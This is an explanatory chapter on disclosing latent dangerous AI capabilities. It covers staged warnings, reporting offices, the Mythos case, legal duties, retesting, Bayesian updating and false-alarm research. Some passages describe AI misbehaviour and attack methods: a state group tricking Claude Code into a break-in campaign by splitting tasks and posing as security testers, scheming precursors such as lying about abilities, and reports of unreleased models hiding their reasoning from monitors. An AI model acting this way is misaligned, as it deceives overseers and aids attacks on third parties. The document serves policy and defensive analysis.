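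The warning gives calendar dates, mentions March, and states how long the repairs take so that people don't wait until August. The repair time shows a network team why it has to start now.

Unlike "Remain vigilant", the complete draft assigns tasks to each group of readers. The factor of 11 comes from the cost-loss rule (1 divided by 9% is about 11), and a company can apply it to its own figures. A company that expects the repairs to work only half the time would use 22. The draft also lists what people don't need to do, so that managers don't disconnect remote access too early.

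Stating the unknowns separately keeps readers from mistaking doubt about the evidence for doubt about whether to act. The review date, 26 April, commits the developer to return with an answer. It is eight weeks after the warning, which is the deadline set in the designation for the new test.

The complete draft is much longer, so its heading gives the hazard and the main instruction for the people who will read only that. The developer could test both drafts by giving each to a separate group and asking how likely the break-in is, when it could happen and what they would do first. With about 170 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if half of one group and 65% of the other chose the right first step. If readers of the complete draft still expected the danger in August, the developer would need to rewrite the sentence about timing.

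## Choosing whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail

The public warning about Model M describes software that network defenders should watch for, and criminals who read it learn that this software is worth building. Security specialists use the term "information hazard" for true information that can help someone cause harm. A warning about a latent capability nearly always contains such information, because defenders have to watch for the same condition that attackers have to supply.

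### What publicity can add to the risk

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), early reporting can work only if, until countermeasures are ready, hostile actors either don't know the capability is available or lack access to a system that has it. Anyone can buy Model M, so defenders depend mainly on criminals not knowing how to get it to carry out the break-in.

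The order in which people find out can therefore change the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that publicity doubles the rate at which suitable harnesses arrive, from 0.5 to 1 a year. Suppose also that repairs halve the chance that the break-in works, from 0.4 to 0.2, but only after two months.

| Who receives the warning | Chance that the capability appears within six months |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9% |
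| Everyone at once | 11% |
| Repairers now, everyone else after two months | 8% |
| Repairers only | 6% |

In the third row, a harness has a 1 − exp(−0.5 × 2/12), or 8%, chance of arriving in the first two months and a 40% chance of working if it does, which contributes 3.2%. The first harness has a 26% chance of arriving in the last four months, but by then only a 20% chance of working, which adds 5.2%.

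The last row, which looks best, assumes that a private warning reaches everyone who has to make repairs. A software maker can send an update to all its customers, but only the company that runs a network can close its unused administrator accounts. If the warning stayed private, thousands of these companies would never hear of the danger.

The ranking also depends on how much attackers learn. If publicity didn't raise the rate, telling everyone at once would also lower the risk to 6%. Harness builders already know that a better harness can raise a model's scores, so leaving that general fact out of a warning would protect nobody. A list of the exact points where Model M fails is more dangerous, because fixing those failures is much of the work of building the harness.

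Every extra recipient also adds to the risk of a leak. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking within six months, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. An issuer that writes to 200 organisations should include only what it could tolerate criminals reading.

### What each group needs

A sensible default is to tell five groups in this order.

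| Recipient | What it needs | What the issuer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own decision-makers | All the results, including failed tests and disagreements | Nothing that bears on the decision |
| Government evaluators | Access to the model and enough detail to repeat the tests | Customer data and unrelated trade secrets |
| People who can repair the exposed systems | The weaknesses, the probability, the time window and how long repairs take | The prompts and the design of the harness |
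| Firms that build on the model | The conditions tested and untested, and a way to check their own products | Records of successful attacks |
| The public | The hazard in plain words, what to do and the review date | Technical details of the unlocking condition |

The warning goes first to the developer's decision-makers because they can restrict access the same day. Government evaluators can then check the result, and may hold classified data that the developer can't obtain. They can also test some of the conditions that Model M's testers couldn't. But a government may want the capability for itself. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi warned that the US government would be making a serious mistake if it took over a model's hacking abilities for offensive use.

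The order should change if an attack has already begun, since criminals then know about the capability and delay mainly hurts defenders.

Firms that build on the model need particular care because one of them may supply the missing condition by accident. Suppose a company that sells office agents builds a new harness to help them finish long jobs without mistakes. If the harness raises Model M's success per step from 90% to 99% on office work, it may do the same for a break-in. The company can't recognise this danger unless it knows which tools, token budgets and network connections the developer tested. If it is about to give the model 500 million tokens per task, it should know that nobody has tried the break-in with that budget.

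The record of tested conditions is hazardous because it shows which changes helped the model. To limit the hazard, the firm can send its harness to the developer, who runs the agreed break-in test and returns only the result. A contract could require this test before the firm releases a harness, and delay the release of any harness that completes at least 97% of the steps. Criminals won't submit their harnesses, and a developer has little control over people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

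### A central office for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues designed a reporting system for the United States after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, research and civil society. It covers "dual-use" capabilities, which can cause serious harm but may also help defenders. Finders, such as developers, outside evaluators and independent researchers, report a capability to a coordinator, ideally a government office. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to defenders, who may be government agencies, AI companies or, for a biological risk, firms that make DNA to order.

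Their main example is a model that, partway through training, turns out to be able to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA repeats the evaluation and informs the National Security Council, while the developer protects the model against theft. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and have them repaired. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. This outcome depends on the year of lead time, since many repairs would still be unfinished after two months.

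O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Each kind of risk would have a working group led by an agency with the relevant expertise, and the office would send reports to the whole group at once. The most urgent threats, such as those that could kill hundreds of people, would go to the President and the National Security Council.

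The interviews also revealed why companies and researchers don't report what they find. Companies fear that an outside body will leak their secrets. Researchers may not know whom to contact, and confirming a result can be illegal, for instance if the only way to prove that a model has designed a banned drug is to make the drug. The proposal therefore includes standard forms, legal protection for people who report, and deadlines like those for reporting cyberattacks. It would have strengthened a reporting duty under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

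O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, and suggested that the office might later collect reports on applications and scaffolds too. An office dealing with latent capabilities would need those reports from the start, because Model M's missing harness could come from a small software firm.

### Reporting the parts before the whole

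In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, want developers to report earlier, when a model has gained only some of the simpler skills that a dangerous capability requires. They call these skills precursory capabilities. By analogy, a thief must be able to hold the tools before he can pick a lock, and pick locks before he can empty a vault.

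They arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. In the earliest zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason that people oversee it and might stop it if they discovered its goals. Closer to the red line, it can lie about its abilities, and closer still, it can do so even under strong oversight.

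Pistillo and Stix propose that a developer report each precursor to a national AI safety institute, such as AISI, as soon as it finds the precursor in its own tests and before it releases the model. They prefer these institutes because they have technical staff and don't compete with developers. Most also have no power to punish, so a company risks less by being frank. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it enforces the law. Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the staff who receive reports from those who investigate companies, or protecting companies that report in good faith.

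Secrecy would increase with each zone. An institute might treat an early precursor as ordinary confidential information but classify a precursor near the red line, so that only people with security clearance and a need to know could read about it. Institutes in different countries would alert one another, and could write "tearlines" as intelligence services do. These are passages that tell a partner enough to act without revealing sources or methods. Tearlines would also suit Model M, since a hospital's network manager needs the list of repairs but not the logs of the attack.

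The proposal's main weakness is that a precursor may be poor evidence of the capability it is meant to predict. Qu's and Howe's experiments showed that a skill can be necessary for a capability without being enough for it. Institutes could therefore receive a constant stream of reports with little idea which ones mattered.

Developers would also have to agree on the precursors. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that the Frontier Model Forum should lead efforts to reach a preliminary consensus. The forum is an industry body, so developers would help choose the signs they would have to report. A safety institute should at least be able to add to the list.

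### When no patch ends the secrecy

O'Brien and colleagues based their system loosely on the way researchers report software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details once users can install it. Publishing does little harm once users have installed the patch. Many finders also set a deadline, often 90 days, so the maker can't delay forever.

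Developers may be unable to patch a capability out of a model. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of one of its models to its general skill at understanding and changing complex software, so removing that ability could also make the model worse at ordinary programming. Safeguards can block harmful requests, but they have to keep working against every new attempt to bypass them.

If the model's weights are public, its developer can't take them back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that users can easily remove the safeguards from such a model. In its example, people found that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse material. The distributor eventually withdrew the model, but copies still circulate widely. Other developers can also build models with the same ability, and a patch to Model M wouldn't fix those.

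The issuer therefore has to choose another time to release the details. For a network break-in, that could be when most of the exposed networks have patched their weaknesses. Biological risks are harder because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software, and some details may have to stay secret indefinitely. The issuer should still review the secrecy regularly, because once hostile groups have learned the details elsewhere, withholding them only handicaps defenders.

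### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and other models would soon have similar abilities. Anthropic's researchers later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that their main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into working attack components and combine these into a complete attack.

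Anthropic first gave access to its model to organisations that could fix vulnerable software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, along with $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Along with a warning, the partners received a tool for finding their own weaknesses, so Anthropic didn't have to know in advance what each of them needed to fix.

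Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet security standards first. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

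It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, while the programme had reached about 200. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, which is a reasonable way to spread the benefit, but those partners' customers are safer only if they install the updates.

Independent tests supported part of the warning. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. It was also the first to take over all of AISI's simulated company network, a 32-step attack it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs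 from about 11% to 60%.

AISI tested the model on a simulated network with no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results didn't show that the model could reliably attack well-defended networks without human help. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* also emphasised this limit.

Five weeks after the announcement, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the first attack could be due to chance, but no model had completed the second before. Anyone still relying on the April tests would have underestimated the model.

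The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to a successor, Mythos 5, under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored access for some US organisations after the government approved it. Defenders who depend on a restricted model can lose it at short notice, so they should use the time they have to make lasting repairs.

### The charge that the warning was marketing

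Sceptics responded to Mythos Preview within days. Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), an article in a Greek newspaper, collects their main arguments:

- Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry attack in 2017, objected that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that nobody could exploit.
- The security blog Flying Penguin pointed out that Mythos Preview's 72.4% success rate at attacking Firefox's JavaScript engine fell to about 4% without two unusually productive flaws.
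- The security company AISLE reproduced another of the model's finds with eight freely available models, one of them very small.
- Humans had reviewed only about 198 of the "thousands" of flaws.
- Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of around $380 billion.

The Firefox figure is the most damaging of these because it shows that an impressive average depended on two cases. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's documentation, but someone who saw only the 72.4% would have been misled. A careful warning would have given both numbers. The point about human review is also fair.

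AISLE's result is harder to interpret. Reproducing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it, so the small models may not match Mythos Preview. To the extent that they do, the claim that Mythos Preview was unique is weaker, but the danger is more widespread and defenders have even more reason to make repairs.

Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?* reports further objections from the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, which the scientist Gary Marcus repeated. She said that Anthropic had published no independent comparisons, that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that nobody could tell how much human help went into the results. AISI's evaluation partly answers the second objection, but it doesn't show how much people steered the searches that found the real flaws.

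thezvi made the case for believing Anthropic. The company had demonstrated real flaws in public, large technology firms had agreed to cooperate, and a false claim would soon have backfired. The partners received free credits and publicity, so their cooperation is weaker evidence than an independent test. Taken together with AISI's results, though, these points make it implausible that Anthropic invented the danger. The sceptics' better arguments are about its size, and Hutchins may be right that defenders have far more resources than criminals. The warning probably helped to sell the company and was still substantially true.

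### A sender who gains by seeming powerful

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's model has some dangerous capability, and that a developer with such a model would always announce it. If half of the developers without such a model would also claim to have one, an announcement should raise the outsider's estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. If only 5% of them would, the estimate should rise to 83%. An announcement is therefore stronger evidence when lying would be expensive, because fewer developers would make false announcements.

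A developer loses sales by withholding a model, which should discourage false warnings, but it loses fewer if it lacks the computing power to serve everyone anyway. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* raised this suspicion about Anthropic, but relied on a memo from OpenAI, a competitor. Formal warnings to investors are weak evidence too, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and so have little reason to leave any out. Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

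An outside test can provide stronger evidence. If a test gives a positive result for 90% of models that have the capability and 10% of those that don't, a positive result multiplies the odds that a model has it by nine, which would raise the 33% to 82%. The tester has to be free to choose the tests and publish a negative result, since otherwise the public may hear only about positive ones.

Developers still decide whether most of these tests happen. In September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had been unable to test the model before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Voluntary access is least dependable when the developer expects a result it won't like. A law that guaranteed access would take this decision away from developers.

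A developer can also let others check some secret claims later. It can write a full report on an unpatched flaw and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Once the flaw is fixed, the developer publishes the report, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the developer knew of the flaw on the earlier date, but it doesn't show how much of the work the model did.

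### Warnings from staff, November 2026

Employees sometimes know about a latent capability months before outsiders do. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said unreleased models had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article also reported that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

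The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep the best models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Both companies responded to Mills. OpenAI pointed to recently introduced safety rules that may delay some of its models. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the report included no response from executives to the specific charge about profit.

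Two dozen sources are enough reason to take the concern seriously, but they can't show what most employees at two large companies think. Outsiders don't know which sources had seen the tests and which had heard about them from colleagues. The report gave no probability, time window or condition that would unlock the capabilities, so a network defender could do little with it. It is more useful to lawmakers and evaluators, who can demand the test records. Representative Greg Casar called for the employees to speak directly to the public.

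Some employees have warned under their own names. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that 1,386 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of development. Signing a general letter is safer than disclosing a particular test result, because the disclosure may break a confidentiality agreement.

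In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no whistleblower protection for people who wanted to report dangerous capabilities at AI companies. California has since passed SB 53, its law on the most advanced models. It forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists, so one who went to Axios would have taken a greater legal risk than one who went to the attorney general. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act.

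### What the law requires

The table summarises the main duties to notify someone. California's duties are those in the law as signed in September 2025.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Act in force; the code applies to companies that signed it | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who must be told | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The public, through published reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services, about incidents | The public, through published reports; a state office, about incidents |
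| When | Within two weeks for a model with "high-impact capabilities"; a safety report by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | A report by release; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Does a change after release trigger a duty? | Yes, if it materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | Yes, if the developer releases a substantially modified version | Broadly as in California |

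The two-week limit in Europe starts when a model meets the legal criterion or the developer learns that it will. Pistillo and Stix consider even two weeks too slow for the authorities to respond well. The code of practice comes closest to covering latent capabilities, because it lists further training, additional tools and more inference compute among the changes that can require a new safety report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new report before offering the change to customers.

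SB 53 also applies to some models that the public can't use. The largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. They may remove details from published documents to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must explain the omissions as far as they can. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover exaggeration as well as false reassurance.

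Illinois has a measure of its own, SB 315, and developers should check its current text for separate notification terms.

If an outside firm published the missing harness for Model M, the developer's duties would differ by jurisdiction. A developer that had signed the European code would have to update its report once it had good reason to think the harness undermined its safety case. In California, it wouldn't have to publish a new report, because it hadn't modified the model. It would generally have to report an incident only after serious harm. None of the three regimes in the table requires the developer to contact the network defenders who would have to make the repairs.

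## Updating, ending and scoring a warning

The warning about Model M runs from 1 March to 31 August, and the model's developer has promised to confirm, change or withdraw it on 26 April. If somebody publishes a good harness on 10 March, network defenders can't wait until 26 April for an update. The issuer therefore needs a list of events that trigger an early review, and someone to watch for them.

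### What should reopen a warning

The events on that list come from the record of which conditions the testers did and didn't try. For Model M, the list might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Change | What reopens the warning | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New harness | A published harness completes at least 97% of the steps in the agreed test | Run the full break-in 60 times with it |
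| Cheaper inference compute | An attempt with 500 million tokens costs less than $10 | Test that budget, for about $600 |
| New access | A customer connects Model M to live network tools | Repeat the break-in in a sealed network with the same tools |
| Further training | The developer offers fine-tuning, or somebody steals the weights | Train a copy on break-ins and test it |
| Outside report | Anyone reports a success that the testers haven't seen | Try to reproduce it |

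The price trigger is easy to overlook because the model doesn't change. If the cost of an attempt with 500 million tokens fell from about $100 to $10, the criminal group could afford 100 attempts instead of ten. Ordinary criminals could then use a condition that previously only a developer could test thoroughly.

The first steps can be quick. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare models on automated benchmarks within days, while testing a particular obstacle takes a few days to a couple of weeks. A developer could tell defenders on the first day that it is checking a report, then publish a new probability two weeks later.

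If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can also restrict access while it checks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. It gives little protection against a sudden, severe harm.

### How often developers retest

Developers' early safety frameworks set retesting intervals mostly by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. In its first draft, from December 2023, OpenAI called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's earlier policy set the interval at a fourfold increase or six months of improvements.

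A trigger based on training compute is precise, but it would miss a harness built by an outside firm, which leaves that compute unchanged. Checks at fixed intervals would catch outside changes, but with a delay. If checks come every six months and the harness is equally likely to arrive on any day, the developer notices it three months late on average. Repairs take two months, so a typical company would finish them five months after criminals got the harness. Monthly checks would cut the average delay to about two weeks. They would be practical if each one only ran new public harnesses through the agreed test, and the developer attempted the full break-in only with harnesses that passed.

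### What monitoring after release can catch

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers reassess released models whenever someone finds a new way to improve them. Developers could watch the leaderboards of agent benchmarks, including Cybench for security tasks, as well as GitHub, research preprints and social media to spot such discoveries. They could also share information about attackers with other companies.

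A harness that criminals keep to themselves won't appear in public sources. Cloud companies might see signs of it, because a search for software flaws can use an unusual amount of inference compute. A spike alone is weak evidence, since legitimate customers also run large jobs. Goemans and colleagues think several signals together would be more useful. For example, if software flagged a customer's requests as dangerous during a spike, the company could inspect selected records, unless the customer was a verified user with a legitimate purpose. They acknowledge that nobody has studied the legal, technical and commercial feasibility of this monitoring in depth. Privacy rules may forbid some of it, and heavy use may become too common to stand out.

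Monitoring has detected at least one harness of the kind that worries Model M's testers. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a harness around the tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work.

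Anthropic could see this because the group was using its service. With a freely downloadable model, the group could have run the same scaffold on its own computers, where the model's developer couldn't see it. The discovery also came after the first break-ins, too late to warn those victims. Other potential victims still benefited from learning that the method worked.

### What silence proves

Suppose a year passes and nobody reports a break-in with Model M. Whether that is reassuring depends on what people could have seen.

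In the first case, nobody can tell whether a suitable harness exists, because criminals may be building one in private. We assume that a successful break-in would become known. The testers initially estimated a 40% chance that the break-in would work on real networks once the harness arrived, and an arrival rate of 0.5 a year.

In 400 of 1,000 hypothetical worlds that fit those estimates, the break-in works, and the year stays quiet only if no harness arrives. The chance of that is exp(−0.5), or 61%, which leaves about 243 quiet worlds. In the other 600, the break-in doesn't work, so the year stays quiet whether or not a harness arrives. The break-in therefore works in about 243 of the 843 quiet worlds, or 29%.

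This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols gives a new value of q after T quiet years:

q′ = q exp(−rT) / (q exp(−rT) + 1 − q).

In the 243 worlds where the break-in works, the harness has not yet arrived and has the usual 22% chance of arriving in the next six months. Multiplying 0.29 by 0.22 gives about 6%, down from 9%.

| Quiet years | Chance that the break-in works (q) | Chance that the capability appears in the next six months |
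|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 9% |
| 1 | 29% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 1% |

The $50,000 repairs are worth making if the probability is above 5%, so a company that hasn't made them would still have reason to do so after one quiet year, but not after two.

The answer is different if everyone can see that no suitable harness has arrived. In that case, nobody has tried the dangerous combination, so the year would have been quiet whether or not the break-in works. Bayes' rule gives 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1), which is still 0.4, and the six-month probability stays at 9%.

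A year without an arrival can still be evidence about the rate. The testers originally estimated r from two arrivals in four years. They now have two in five years, which lowers r to 0.4 and the six-month probability to about 7%. The lower probability reflects slower progress on harnesses and isn't evidence that networks are harder to break into.

A lack of known cases is most informative after the harness has arrived. Suppose that, if the break-in worked, there would be an 80% chance of a known case within three months. Three months without one would then lower q from 0.4 to about 0.12.

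All these figures depend on break-ins becoming known. If victims noticed and reported only half of them, a year without reported break-ins, and with no view of the harness, would only lower q to 0.35. There would also be a 9% chance that criminals had already succeeded without anyone finding out. Before treating a lack of reports as reassuring, the issuer should ask how often victims discover such attacks and whom they tell.

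### Repeated false alarms

If an issuer's probabilities are right, about nine out of ten warnings that give a 10% chance of an event will pass without one. Many officials fear that people stop responding after several such warnings. Researchers have tested this mainly with tornadoes and floods, using the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no event follows. The ratio is about 75% for US tornado warnings.

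The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from casualty data. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. But they had no data on whether people took shelter, so they could only infer that residents had learned to ignore warnings.

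In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 residents by telephone about what they had done in 17 weather events, within about a month of each. Where a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower. For example, if 80% of people acted in one county, about 77% would act in a similar county with the higher ratio. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

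Yet residents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were in their area. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. These ratings didn't predict what residents did, which makes it hard to explain how the actual ratio could have influenced them. The survey's response rate was only 11%, and the 804 people lived in just 17 counties, so some other difference between those counties might be responsible. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution.

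A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It matched survey answers from 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States to county records. The actual false alarm ratio predicted neither what people believed about false alarms nor whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, the average ratio in these counties was almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been a false alarm. Because so few respondents lived in areas with reliable warnings, the study may have missed a benefit from reducing false alarms.

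Newer Japanese studies also have conflicting results. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) studied 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture who had received a heavy-rain warning in 2023. Those who had perceived many false alarms before the storm were not significantly less likely to take any kind of precaution. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) studied 997 people on Kyushu and found that those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come.

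Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied damage in 127 municipalities during the 2018 floods. Higher false alarm ratios were associated with more deaths, injuries and property losses. This evidence is weaker than the number of municipalities suggests, because the researchers had only one ratio for each of four prefectures. They also had to use warning records from the same floods to represent residents' earlier experience.

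| Study | Effect of more actual false alarms | Effect of more perceived false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | – |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear effect | More protective action |
| Matsuda and colleagues | – | No clear effect |
| Watanabe and colleagues | – | Less evacuation |
| Kotani and colleagues | More deaths, injuries and losses | – |

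Frequent false alarms probably reduce the response to some warnings, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The findings don't justify withholding a well-founded warning to protect the issuer's reputation. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short lead times affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Better forecasting can reduce false alarms and missed events together. According to Kotani and colleagues, the share of Japanese flood warnings that were followed by a flood rose from 17% to 41% between 2012 and 2017, while the share of floods that had a warning rose from 80% to 95%.

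Stating a probability in the warning may also help. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both decisions and compliance. A reader who was told the chance was "about 9%" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

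When a warning ends without the predicted event, the issuer can also explain why. Trainor and colleagues noted that the US weather service had no way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them suspected lies. A short account of what the issuer knew at the time might move some people from the second view to the first.

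Issuing warnings more often has another drawback that the false alarm ratio doesn't measure. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada in which frequent evacuation advisories raised evacuation rates at first. The benefit later faded, and people who had become used to the advisories took the absence of one as a reason to stay. An AI developer that publishes many warnings could likewise lead defenders to assume that any model without one is safe.

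### Ending a warning

When Model M's warning reaches 31 August with no break-in, the developer should renew it with new dates. Six months with no break-in and no view of the harness lower the chance of a break-in over the next six months only from 9% to about 8%, which is still above the 5% at which the repairs are worthwhile.

A good reason to end the warning is a change in the hazard or the evidence. For example, the developer might retire the model, or tests on more realistic networks might show that the break-in fails even with an excellent harness. The end of a time window doesn't change the hazard or the evidence. After the 2024 Nankai Trough advisory, the governor of Ehime reminded residents that ending special precautions did not remove the underlying threat.

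The final notice should give the reason, the precautions to keep and the ones to drop, and the events that would bring the warning back. Suppose the developer retires Model M on 30 November. It could write:

> Our warning about Model M ends today. We have closed the model to all customers, and we have no sign that anyone outside the company has a copy. Other companies' models may have the same ability, and we have not tested them. We recommend keeping the repairs you have made and leaving unused administrator accounts closed. If you planned to disconnect remote access because of Model M, you no longer need to. We will issue a new warning if we learn that somebody has stolen a copy, or if our next model does as well in the same tests.

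In the notice, the developer separates the risk it has removed from those that remain, and doesn't claim that networks are safe. It keeps the precautions that cost almost nothing to continue. The developer should send the notice to everyone who received the original warning, including the firms that built products on the model, and add it to the original warning's web page. Otherwise, somebody who finds the March warning a year later could spend money on a threat that no longer exists.

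### The Brier score

A warning with a probability and a time window can be scored once the window closes. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each warning, the scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the stated probability, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all the warnings:

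Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of warnings, pᵢ is the probability in each and oᵢ is its outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Here are four invented warnings.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No event | 0.01 |
| 20% | No event | 0.04 |
| 30% | Event | 0.49 |
| 60% | Event | 0.16 |

The squared differences add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.175. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

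The score encourages honesty because both exaggerating a danger and playing it down make the expected score worse. If the true chance of an event is π and the issuer states p, the expected score is π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p², which simplifies to π(1 − π) + (p − π)². The issuer can't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals π.

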